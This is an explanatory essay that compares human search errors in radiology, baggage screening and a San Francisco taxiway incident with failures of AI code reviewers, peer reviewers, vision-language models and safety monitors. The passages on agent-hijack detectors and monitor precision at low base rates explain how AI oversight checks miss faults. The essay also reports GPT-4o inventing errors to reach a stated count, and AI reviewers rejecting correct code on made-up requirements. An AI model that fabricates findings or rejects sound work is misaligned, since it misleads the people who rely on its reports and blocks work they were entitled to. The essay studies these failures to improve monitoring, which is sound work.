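An AI reviewer that reports one security fault in a file and overlooks eight others looks much like a radiologist who finds one lesion and misses the rest. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They had the model Qwen2.5-32B insert one, three, five or nine security faults into real code files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read), with 1,000 files for each number of faults in each of four programming languages.

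Five models (Qwen2.5-32B itself, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and GPT-4o-mini) then had to name every type of fault in a file, choosing from a list of 25. The table gives their recall, the percentage of inserted faults they named, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Language | 1 fault | 3 faults | 5 faults | 9 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70–95 | 24–62 | 21–54 | 15–46 |
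| C++ | 64–90 | 27–53 | 19–45 | 18–45 |
| JavaScript | 78–96 | 41–61 | 32–50 | 23–43 |
| Python | 47–55 | 31–40 | 40–51 | 45–59 |

The Python row leaves out Mistral because Mistral's published Python figures match its C figures to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

Pushkar and colleagues report that recall is typically 0.3 to 0.4 in files with nine faults, and describe the models as "giving up" after finding a few issues. The Python results don't fit this description, because recall fell at three faults and then rose again. The numbers of faults found don't fit it either. In C, Llama found an average of 0.9 faults in files with one, 1.9 in files with three, 2.7 in files with five and 4.2 in files with nine. It found a smaller share as the number of faults rose, but it did not stop at a fixed number.

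A bigger problem is that the files with nine faults did not contain the same faults as the files with one. To fit nine into a file, the inserting model may have had to use fault types that suited the code less well and were harder to recognise. Pushkar and colleagues also don't describe checking that the model inserted every fault they asked for. If it inserted only six of the nine, a perfect reviewer would score 67 percent.

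### Papers with several planted errors

Later tests used stronger models. Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100, while the weakest system, a commercial review tool, caught 30. So a model can find well over a third of the errors even when a document contains ten, although errors in psychology papers may be easier or harder to find than security faults. Litvak did not test copies with a single error, so we don't know whether GPT-5.5 would have caught more of the errors if each had appeared alone.

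Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the closest AI test of satisfaction of search so far, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They made three faulty copies of each of 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning, with about four errors per copy. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and the mix varied at random between copies. If a blatant error distracts a reviewer, the other errors in that copy should be harder to find. Together, the reviewing systems detected 47 percent of errors when the worst other error in the same copy was subtle, 50 percent when it was clear and 45 percent when it was blatant.

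The five-point difference between blatant and clear neighbours could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 12 points. The test could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 10-point drop among the untrained participants in the forest experiment. Zubeldia and colleagues also point out that every copy contained several errors, so the test cannot show what happens when an error has no neighbours.

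### Other reasons why recall might fall

Even if every requested fault had been present in the code benchmark, recall could have fallen for reasons unrelated to satisfaction of search, such as where the faults were in the file. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) moved the same 15 security faults to different places in files of up to 25,000 characters. Six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were worse at finding faults near the end of the longer files. If the model inserting the faults tends to put a lone fault near the top but spreads nine across the file, a larger share of the nine will be where reviewers are more likely to miss them.

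The direction of the position effect can differ between tasks. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures of coding agents, found only 19 to 26 percent of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of an agent's steps, but 54 to 57 percent of those around the middle. An early error often leaves no visible turning point, because everything after it builds on the same flawed plan.

The length of the material also matters. Sovrano and colleagues raised recall by more than a third on average by cutting files into smaller pieces, but this also produced more false alarms. Pushkar and colleagues kept file length within a narrow range, so length probably explains little of their result. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), though, failed agent transcripts contained 7.6 errors on average, and longer ones contained more. Models were worse at picking out the decisive error in longer transcripts, but this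 could be due to the length, the extra errors or both.

Models may also tend to give answers of a certain length. A model that always lists three problems can find every fault in a file with three, but at most a third of the faults in a file with nine. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of a whole paper in one pass with reviews that went through it passage by passage. Going passage by passage raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average number of comments per paper from 3.7 to about 13. On a separate set of papers with planted errors, it raised that model's recall from 31 to 56 percent and GPT-5.5's from 60 to 72 percent. Going passage by passage changes both how the model reads and how much it writes, so answer length may account for only part of the gain.

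Finally, a model may expect a certain number of faults. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. The prompt stated an exact number of errors, which was either two too high or two too low. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one. In one passage, GPT-4o found a single real error and made up five others to reach the stated six. The number hardly affected how many errors the two Gemini models reported. Pushkar and colleagues gave their models no number, but a model that has mostly seen files with one or two known faults may expect about that many.

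### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would follow one fixed fault, as Berbaum and Hollingworth did. Suppose 100 code files each contain a subtle fault, such as a permission check that tests the wrong user's ID. Each file also has a second version in which an easy fault, a password in plain text, replaces a harmless line of the same length elsewhere in the file. An AI monitor reviews the two versions in separate sessions and lists every fault it finds. Imagine these results for the subtle fault:

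- found in both versions: 50 files
- found only when it was alone: 20 files
- found only when the easy fault was present: 5 files
- missed in both versions: 25 files

Recall of the subtle fault is 70 percent when it is the only fault in the file and 55 percent when the file also contains another fault. Random variation between runs should change the monitor's answers about as often in one direction as in the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 in only about one in 250 such experiments. The position of the fault and the length of the file can't explain the drop either, because both stayed the same.

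The monitor might still leave out the subtle fault because it tends to give short lists or expects only one fault. To limit this, the experimenters could ask for the ten most suspicious lines in every version, so the easy fault would take up only one place.

A monitor that has to name ten lines will also name some harmless ones, and it may pick the one with the subtle fault by luck. The experimenters therefore need copies without that fault, to see how often the monitor flags the same line anyway. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), an AI judge that saw only a user's request and an agent's final reply seemed to catch 34 to 76 percent of four kinds of fault. The judge could not have detected these faults, because none of them had changed the reply, and it flagged the clean runs just as often.

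This experiment would need only two versions of each file because it follows one fault per file, or four versions counting the copies without the subtle fault. Zubeldia and colleagues decided against testing each error on its own because that would have taken 60 extra copies for five papers alone.

If recall still dropped, further versions of the test could help find the cause. If the cause is early stopping, the monitor should write less reasoning after its first find than it does when it has found nothing. The amount of reasoning would roughly correspond to the search times in the forest experiment. This kind of early stopping differs from stopping at the first sign that agrees with a cue, because here a real fault ends the search. If the cause is perceptual set, the drop should shrink when the easy fault is of the same type as the subtle one.

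## Rare cancers and rare weapons missed in screening

Most pictures in the forest experiment contained at least one face, but professional screeners mostly look at images with nothing to find. According to Wolfe, there are only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, and weapons in hand luggage are rare too.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers with no screening experience searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Psychologists call the increase in misses the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage search, cutting the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 percent increased the miss rate fourfold.

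People also seem more likely to miss a particular target the rarer it is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the 30 rarest items, which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players had less practice with those items, so expectation may not be the only cause.

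### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect also occurs in experts doing their real job. They inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The inserted cases raised the base rate of cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the base rate was 50 percent.

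The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The availability check therefore succeeds, at least for the group.

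It is less certain that expectation caused the difference, because the base rate was not the only thing that changed. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that no patient would come back for needless tests, which alone could have made them more willing to report something. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. They add that a cleaner experiment is impractical, because radiologists would immediately notice if half the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer, and a laboratory test with a cancer rate of 1 percent would need thousands of healthy cases.

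A stricter criterion would fit this pattern but may not explain the whole difference. The usual assumption is that the suspicion scores of healthy and diseased films follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27 to 20 percent would have raised misses from 12 to about 17 percent, well short of the observed 30 percent. Shorter searches or other differences between the clinic and the laboratory could explain the rest. So could chance, because the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from only 50 readings.

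Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical smear tests and in newly trained airport screeners. He suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers missed in breast screening. That estimate attributes the whole gap between the 12 and 30 percent miss rates to rarity, so it is closer to an upper limit.

### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

A 2003 study by Gur and colleagues seems to contradict these findings. Radiologists in a laboratory read images at different base rates of disease, and their "area under the curve" (AUC) did not change. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased film gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It measures sensitivity and does not depend on the cut-off for reporting disease, so it would stay the same if radiologists had only become more reluctant to report. Evans and colleagues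 point out that a 2008 reanalysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with the base rate. Gur's result is therefore evidence against a loss of sensitivity, but radiologists could still miss more cases when disease is rare.

Other experiments question how general the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses of rare targets were response errors. When "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, people press that key too quickly, and they can often correct themselves when allowed to. Such errors probably matter less for radiologists, who have to complete a report. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show one.

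Where the effect does occur, searchers may be demanding more evidence before they report a target, stopping sooner, or both. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews evidence for both in baggage searches, including findings that people answer "absent" faster and look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

*No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, April 2026) reported a search in which people did not stop sooner when the target was rare. In two experiments, about 100 volunteers had to rotate virtual cubes on a screen to find a letter T among Ls on the cubes' faces. The T was present in 10 percent of searches for one group and 50 percent for the other.

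When there was no T, both groups uncovered about 95 percent of the hidden faces, and the 10 percent group searched for as long as the 50 percent group. Yet the 10 percent group missed a larger share of the Ts. In more than 90 percent of the misses in either group, the T had been in view. Dewis and colleagues suspect that the 10 percent group had set a stricter criterion for reporting a T. The difference between the groups was smaller than in ordinary visual searches, so early stopping may normally add to it. If so, making sure that a screener has looked everywhere would prevent only some of the misses.

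### One sentence of instructions

People normally learn that targets are rare by searching and finding nothing, but instructions can have a similar effect. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave two groups of students the same search task, with instructions that differed in one sentence. They told one group that each display could have one or two targets, and the other that each would have up to two, which wrongly implied that some had none.

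The students who expected few targets found fewer, raised fewer false alarms and gave up sooner than the other group. The difference lasted throughout the experiment, although both groups searched displays with the same mix of targets. Nobody received feedback, so students who stopped early and found few targets had no reason to change their expectations. The effect appeared only in displays with a single target. Cox and colleagues tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random. However, the group with high expectations was tested later in the semester, when student volunteers tend to do worse, so the timing probably doesn't explain its better results.

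Most professional screeners also get little feedback. An airport screener who stops a bag soon learns whether the suspicion was right, but may never hear about a weapon in a bag that went through. The prevalence effect has been hard to reduce, although researchers have tried remedies such as adding known targets to searches, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

### How strict a reviewer should be

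A reviewer should demand more evidence when faults are rare, and a short calculation gives the amount. Let *p* be the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence in a faulty case, divided by the probability of seeing it in a sound one. If a certain kind of shadow appears on 30 percent of diseased films and 1 percent of healthy ones, its likelihood ratio is 30. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the case is faulty:

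odds of a fault = likelihood ratio × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the reviewer should flag a case when a fault is more likely than not, meaning that these odds are above 1. Rearranging gives the bar that the evidence must clear:

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The ratio needed for a flag is 1 at a base rate of 50 percent and 99 at a base rate of 1 percent. The shadow with a ratio of 30 would therefore be flagged in the first setting but not in the second, although the film is the same.

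In screening, though, a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm. Passing a case risks the cost of a miss, weighted by the probability of a fault. Flagging it risks the cost of a false alarm, weighted by the probability that the case is sound. The reviewer should flag the case when the first amount is larger, so the bar becomes:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

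If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as calling back a healthy woman, rather than equally bad, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a callback falls from 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1 percent. At the 0.3 percent typical of breast screening, it falls from 332 to about 3.4.

Some of the prevalence effect is therefore good reasoning. It becomes a mistake when screeners demand more evidence because a target is rare, but don't lower that demand to account for the serious harm of a miss. People do take consequences into account to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at detecting rare targets when these earned a larger reward, but that rarity still affected them more than reward did. The calculation also applies only to evidence the reviewer has examined. Stopping a search early needs a separate justification, such as a shortage of time.

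### Why most alerts are false when faults are rare

The base rate also determines how many of a reviewer's alerts are true, a share known as precision. If the reviewer catches a share *h* of the faulty cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then:

precision = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose an AI monitor catches 80 percent of faulty transcripts and raises false alarms on 5 percent of sound ones. At a base rate of 2 percent, 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts are faulty. The monitor catches 1,600 of them and also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 sound ones, so about 25 percent of its alerts are true. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it catches 80 faulty transcripts and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.6 percent of its alerts are true, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same. To make half of its alerts true at the lower base rate while still catching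 80 percent of the faulty transcripts, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08 percent.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful, because an alert is evidence of a fault. Its likelihood ratio is 16 (the 80 percent hit rate divided by the 5 percent false alarm rate). At a base rate of 2 percent, the ratio would have to exceed 49 to justify following up an alert if a miss and a needless check were equally bad. With a ratio of 16, following up is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a needless check. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a miss must be more than about 62 times as bad, which may well be true if the fault is a stolen customer database and the check takes five minutes.

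Rarity also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. If one transcript in 1,000 is faulty, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge B is more accurate overall, but judge A scores higher on the measure the researchers recommend, which is the average of two shares: the bad answers a judge gets right and the good answers it gets right.

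Collot and colleagues want a judge that can compare how often different models break rules. For someone who wants to stop violations, Judge A is the better choice if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 16 misses but raises 64 extra false alarms.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) applied the precision formula to systems that check whether an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. One was Meta's AlignmentCheck, which reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and flags a session if any action seems to pursue a goal the user did not set. The researchers ran it with two models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDrift, and calculated its precision at a base rate of 2 percent.

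| Benchmark and model | Hijacked sessions flagged | Sound sessions flagged | True alerts at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift, Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The Llama version had a high AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but nine out of ten of its alerts would be false at this base rate. Precision also depends on how hard the sound sessions are to tell from hijacked ones, and AgentDrift includes some that are especially hard. For a simpler detector trained on that benchmark, precision at a 2 percent base rate ranged from 11.7 percent with only ordinary sound sessions to 3.9 percent with only hard ones. A developer who tests a monitor on easy sound sessions will therefore underestimate how many false alerts it will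 produce.

### Could a monitor come to expect clean cases?

The precision formula applies only if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when faults become rarer, and people's rates often change. The prevalence effect builds up over recent experience, so a screener who has just passed 300 harmless bags is more likely to pass the next one. An AI monitor that starts a new session for each transcript carries nothing over from previous ones, so it starts every verdict from the same point unless someone changes the model or its input.

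The monitor could still come to expect clean cases if it reviewed many transcripts in one session, with its long run of "safe" verdicts in view, or if its instructions mentioned that attacks are rare. Yang's experiment with stated error counts makes it plausible that such instructions would have an effect. Training could also set a default criterion, and a model trained on equal numbers of faulty and sound cases might start with one suited to a fault rate of 50 percent.

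An engineer might tell the monitor that faults are rare and then raise the cut-off for the same reason. This may count the base rate twice, as the radiologist did by giving the referral letter its full weight again. The monitor would then miss more faults than the engineer intended.

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agents, and none varied the share of attacks among its test cases. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the cases, far more than a company would normally expect among its own agents. Varying this share would still not reproduce the conditions of human screening, where one person judges many cases in a row, if the monitor judged every case in a new session.

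In a direct test, the monitor would judge 50 transcripts and then a test transcript in the same session. The first 50 would all be sound in one version and half faulty in the other. Session length and the test transcript's position would stay the same, so only the mix of earlier transcripts would differ. If the monitor shares the human effect, it should miss more faults and raise fewer false alarms after 50 sound transcripts than after the mixed set.

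### AI reviewers that reject correct work

Experiments on code review suggest that AI models often set their criterion too low. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models) to decide whether short programs met a written requirement, without running them. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy, and the models judged each program separately.

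On one set of 164 pairs of correct and buggy programs, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any problem, it rejected 73 percent. The longer prompt led it to reject 77 more correct programs, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. Across all five models, nearly half of the wrong rejections were based on a supposed logic error, often with no example input that would make the program fail. Another 14 percent were based on a requirement that the model had made up.

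The longer prompt called for the verdict before the explanation. GPT-4o writes its answer in order, so the extra rejections probably did not come from imaginary faults it reasoned its way into while explaining. The request for a fix seems to have been enough to create an expectation of faults. The instructions in the experiment by Cox and colleagues had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

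*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also checked whether the programs labelled correct were in fact correct. One benchmark's test code never called its own tests, so any program that loaded had passed. The table shows how often the models rejected programs labelled correct.

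| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed programs checked individually | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so the drop from 60.7 to 20.3 percent comes mainly from the change of models and settings. The last two rows also include Java versions of some programs. Many of the remaining "false" rejections were correct. Farrag examined the rejected programs more closely and found 39 more that were defective, and a reviewer had identified the defect in 29 of them. The 5.9 percent may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. Asking for an explanation and a fix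 still increased false rejections on every set of labels, but by far less than in the original study.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) found a similar imbalance in hardware design when 12 models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit descriptions. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but the 12 models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs. GPT-4.1 rejected the most and GPT-5.4 rejected 29 percent, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 2 percent, so the low criterion is common but not universal.

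Mahmud instructed every model in the benchmark not to assume that code was correct just because its syntax was valid. This instruction may have contributed, but Mahmud did not test the models without it. Three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when the prompt required them to trace the circuit's behaviour before giving a verdict, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. They had become better at telling good designs from bad ones, which a higher cut-off for rejecting designs would not achieve on its own.

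All of these code-review tests used a fixed share of buggy programs, so they can't show whether the models would become stricter or more lenient as bugs became rarer. The models' usual mistake was to report faults that were not there, unlike people looking for rare targets, who report too few.

When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. At Farrag's lowest estimate, the newer models wrongly reject 5.9 percent of correct programs and catch about 99 percent of buggy ones. If one program in 100 is buggy, about six out of every seven rejections will be wrong.

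People often have to check such alerts, and the base rate of real faults among the alerts they check is the monitor's precision. In the example with a precision of 1.6 percent, that base rate is nearly the same as the one faced by the radiologists in the clinic, who missed 30 percent of the cancers. So even if an AI monitor's performance doesn't decline over many clean cases, the prevalence effect can still cause the people checking its alerts to miss real faults.

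## An airliner lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco

Screeners who rarely find anything come to expect that they will find nothing. Pilots who often fly to the same airport form a more specific expectation, that it will look the way it usually does. Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, such an expectation led an Air Canada crew to fly within 20 feet of another airliner at San Francisco.

*Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the approach. The Airbus A320, flying from Toronto with 140 people on board, had permission to land on runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways. The airport had closed the left-hand runway, 28L, at 11 p.m. and turned off its lights. Four airliners were waiting on taxiway C, which runs along the right side of 28R.

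The pilots had received notice of the closure twice. It was on page 8 of a 27-page package they were given before the flight, and in the middle of a 14-line message, all in capitals, that they printed out during the flight. The captain remembered seeing the first notice, but said they had paid it little attention because they were due to land before the closure. Their scheduled landing was actually three minutes after the closure began. The first officer couldn't recall the first notice, and neither pilot could recall reading about the closure in the second.

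The captain had never seen runway 28L with its lights off. The first officer had landed at San Francisco two nights earlier, shortly before 28L closed for the night. Both therefore expected to see two lit runways, with theirs on the right. The captain mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R.

### Green lights on a supposed runway

Much of what the crew could see was consistent with this mistake. The waiting aircraft formed a straight line of lights, and the wingtip lights on two of them were about as far apart as the edges of the runway. A lit runway was visible to the left, where 28L should have been.

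Other cues indicated that the aircraft was lined up with a taxiway. The lights along the centre of the taxiway were green, whereas those on a runway are white. Yellow warning lights flashed in the pavement, and the taxiway had no approach lights or full-length edge lights. A radio guidance signal would also have shown that the aircraft was off course, but the first officer had missed the step of tuning it in, and the captain had not noticed.

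The first officer was looking down at his charts when the captain lined up with the taxiway. When he looked up, he assumed the captain had the right runway. The captain had noticed lights across the surface ahead, probably the yellow warning lights, and taken them for an aircraft. At 300 feet, the first officer asked the tower to confirm they could land. The controller checked runway 28R, which was empty, and correctly told them so, but the crew applied the answer to the taxiway.

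The captain of the first waiting aircraft asked over the radio, "where is that guy going?" The crew of the second switched on their landing lights. At 89 feet, the Air Canada pilots began to abort the landing. Their aircraft sank to about 60 feet before it climbed. It passed 10 to 20 feet above the second aircraft, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB traced the mistake mainly to the pilots' poor review of the closure notices. It listed expectation bias as a contributing factor, along with fatigue, the untuned guidance signal and poor teamwork. It described expectation bias as the tendency to fit what one perceives to what one expects, and to look for confirming evidence more than contrary evidence. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and the NTSB noted that tired people find it harder to adapt to new information.

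In interviews a week or more after the incident, the pilots recalled seeing the green lights, but by then they knew they had lined up with a taxiway. If they noticed the colour at the time, they perceived the signal but interpreted it according to what they expected. The cockpit voice recording could have shown whether they did, but later flights had overwritten it.

In a similar incident that December, a Horizon Air crew in Washington state landed on a taxiway next to an unlit runway. They mistook the taxiway's blue edge lights for dim white ones. In this case, the pilots' expectation seems to have affected the colour they saw as well as what they concluded from it.

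A Delta flight landed at San Francisco four minutes before the Air Canada approach, and it offers a rough comparison. Its pilots knew that 28L was closed, but the taxiway lights looked like a runway to them too, and they wondered whether they were lined up with the right runway. So the scene was confusing even to a crew without the false expectation. They checked their position against the navigation system's guidance, and at about 300 feet they saw "28R" painted on the ground. The Delta pilots had both better information about the closure and working guidance, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference, although their first officer credited the guidance.

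### Pilots who did not see a jet on the runway

The Air Canada pilots saw lights and misread them. In simulator experiments on head-up displays, some pilots have failed to report an aircraft in front of them. A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's view of the outside world, so the pilot doesn't have to look down at the instruments.

Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, had eight airline pilots fly landing approaches in poor visibility in a Boeing 727 simulator, 18 with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. After many normal landings, another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds with conventional instruments. Two of the eight never saw the aircraft when using the head-up display and flew into it,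 while nobody missed it with conventional instruments.

In a 1985 experiment with still images, Weintraub, Haines and Randle found that six of eight pilots using a head-up display missed a jet on the runway. *A Breakdown in Simultaneous Information Processing* (Haines, 1991) treated the problem as a failure to take in two sources of information at once. On this view, a pilot following the display's symbols may not process the scene behind them, even though both are in the same line of sight.

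Unlike the Air Canada crew, who mistook an obstacle for something harmless, these pilots reported nothing, which suggests a perceptual error. Expectation may also have contributed, because the runway had been empty on every earlier approach. The experiment is limited because the head-up display differed from the conventional instruments in content as well as position, and because eight pilots are too few to estimate how common such misses are.

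The Air Canada crew also said they never saw the four planes on the taxiway, although they had seen some of the planes' lights. So a single approach can involve both kinds of error.

### Dogs with five legs

An AI model given an image receives all of it, so it can't miss a runway because it was looking at its instruments. It could still make the Air Canada crew's mistake if what it learned in training overrides what the image shows.

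In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra star to a flag. They also removed a row from chessboards and changed optical illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong. They then asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

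The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged only 17 percent on the altered ones in the main test. For animals with an extra leg, they were right 2 percent of the time. Even the 17 percent overstates their performance, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, which guessing would get right half the time. Without the illusions, the average is about 11 percent.

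The familiar answer made up 76 percent of the models' answers to altered pictures, and about nine in ten of their wrong answers. The perfect score on normal pictures doesn't show that the models can count legs, because a model can say that a dog has four legs without counting them. But a model that merely counted badly would give a range of wrong numbers, whereas these models kept giving the number that is usually right.

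Removing the background raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and halved the share of familiar answers. The background had apparently helped the models recognise the subject and so led them to give the familiar answer. Asking them to check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference.

The models could also pick up an expectation from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per square followed a regular pattern, except in one square. When asked about the odd square, the models were right 22 percent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. The grids could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had invented them.

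Some of the altered pictures were hard for people too. Human scores under time pressure ranged from about 45 to 96 percent, so the models may have failed partly because some pictures were difficult to read.

### Newer models and easier pictures

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in May 2026, largely removes that difficulty. It contains 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the numbers are small. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds and chose a number, and their majority vote was right for 98.9 percent of the normal pictures and 97.5 percent of the altered ones. Majority votes hide individual slips, but these results show that the extra or missing parts were easy to see.

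The current version of the study covers 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average accuracy was 91.6 percent on normal pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones. In 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the familiar number. The models had four answers to choose from, so random errors would have matched the familiar number about a third of the time. The results were almost the same when the models had to fill in the number themselves.

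Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent on altered ones. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 64.6 and 62.1 percent on the altered pictures. So a high score on normal pictures is weak evidence that a model will notice something unusual.

The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 17 to 49.5 percent can't be read as a year's progress. The newer results show that the problem persisted in models released in mid-2026. Alzahrani and colleagues ran their main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, which might have hurt the scores. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

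A warning that some images had been altered helped about as much, raising the average for all 16 models by 4.3 points to 53.8 percent. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", had almost no effect, so the expectation seems to come from recognising the subject in the picture rather than from reading its name.

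The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the familiar number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. The NTSB similarly said the Air Canada crew would have found it hard to notice that the taxiway lacked approach lights, because people are poor at detecting omissions. An AI monitor could also fail to notice that a program lacks a safety check it would normally have, although the animal pictures alone are not enough to show this.

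### Attention on the right part of the picture

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to pick up the evidence or picked it up and didn't use it. Researchers studied this question in radiologists by tracking their gaze. They can study it in models by examining attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input at each stage of processing. The model divides an image into small patches, and every patch gets a weight.

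Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared these weights with the image regions that people had marked as containing the evidence for the answer. A model processes its input in a series of layers. In the early layers, most attention went to the words of the question. In the later layers, more went to the image, mainly to the marked region. This pattern held even when the model's answer was wrong, and across several families of open models.

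The researchers then used the later layers' attention to highlight the relevant region of each image, and gave the highlighted images back to the models. Accuracy improved consistently without any retraining. The models could therefore use the evidence better when it stood out, although highlighting one region also makes the rest of the image less distracting.

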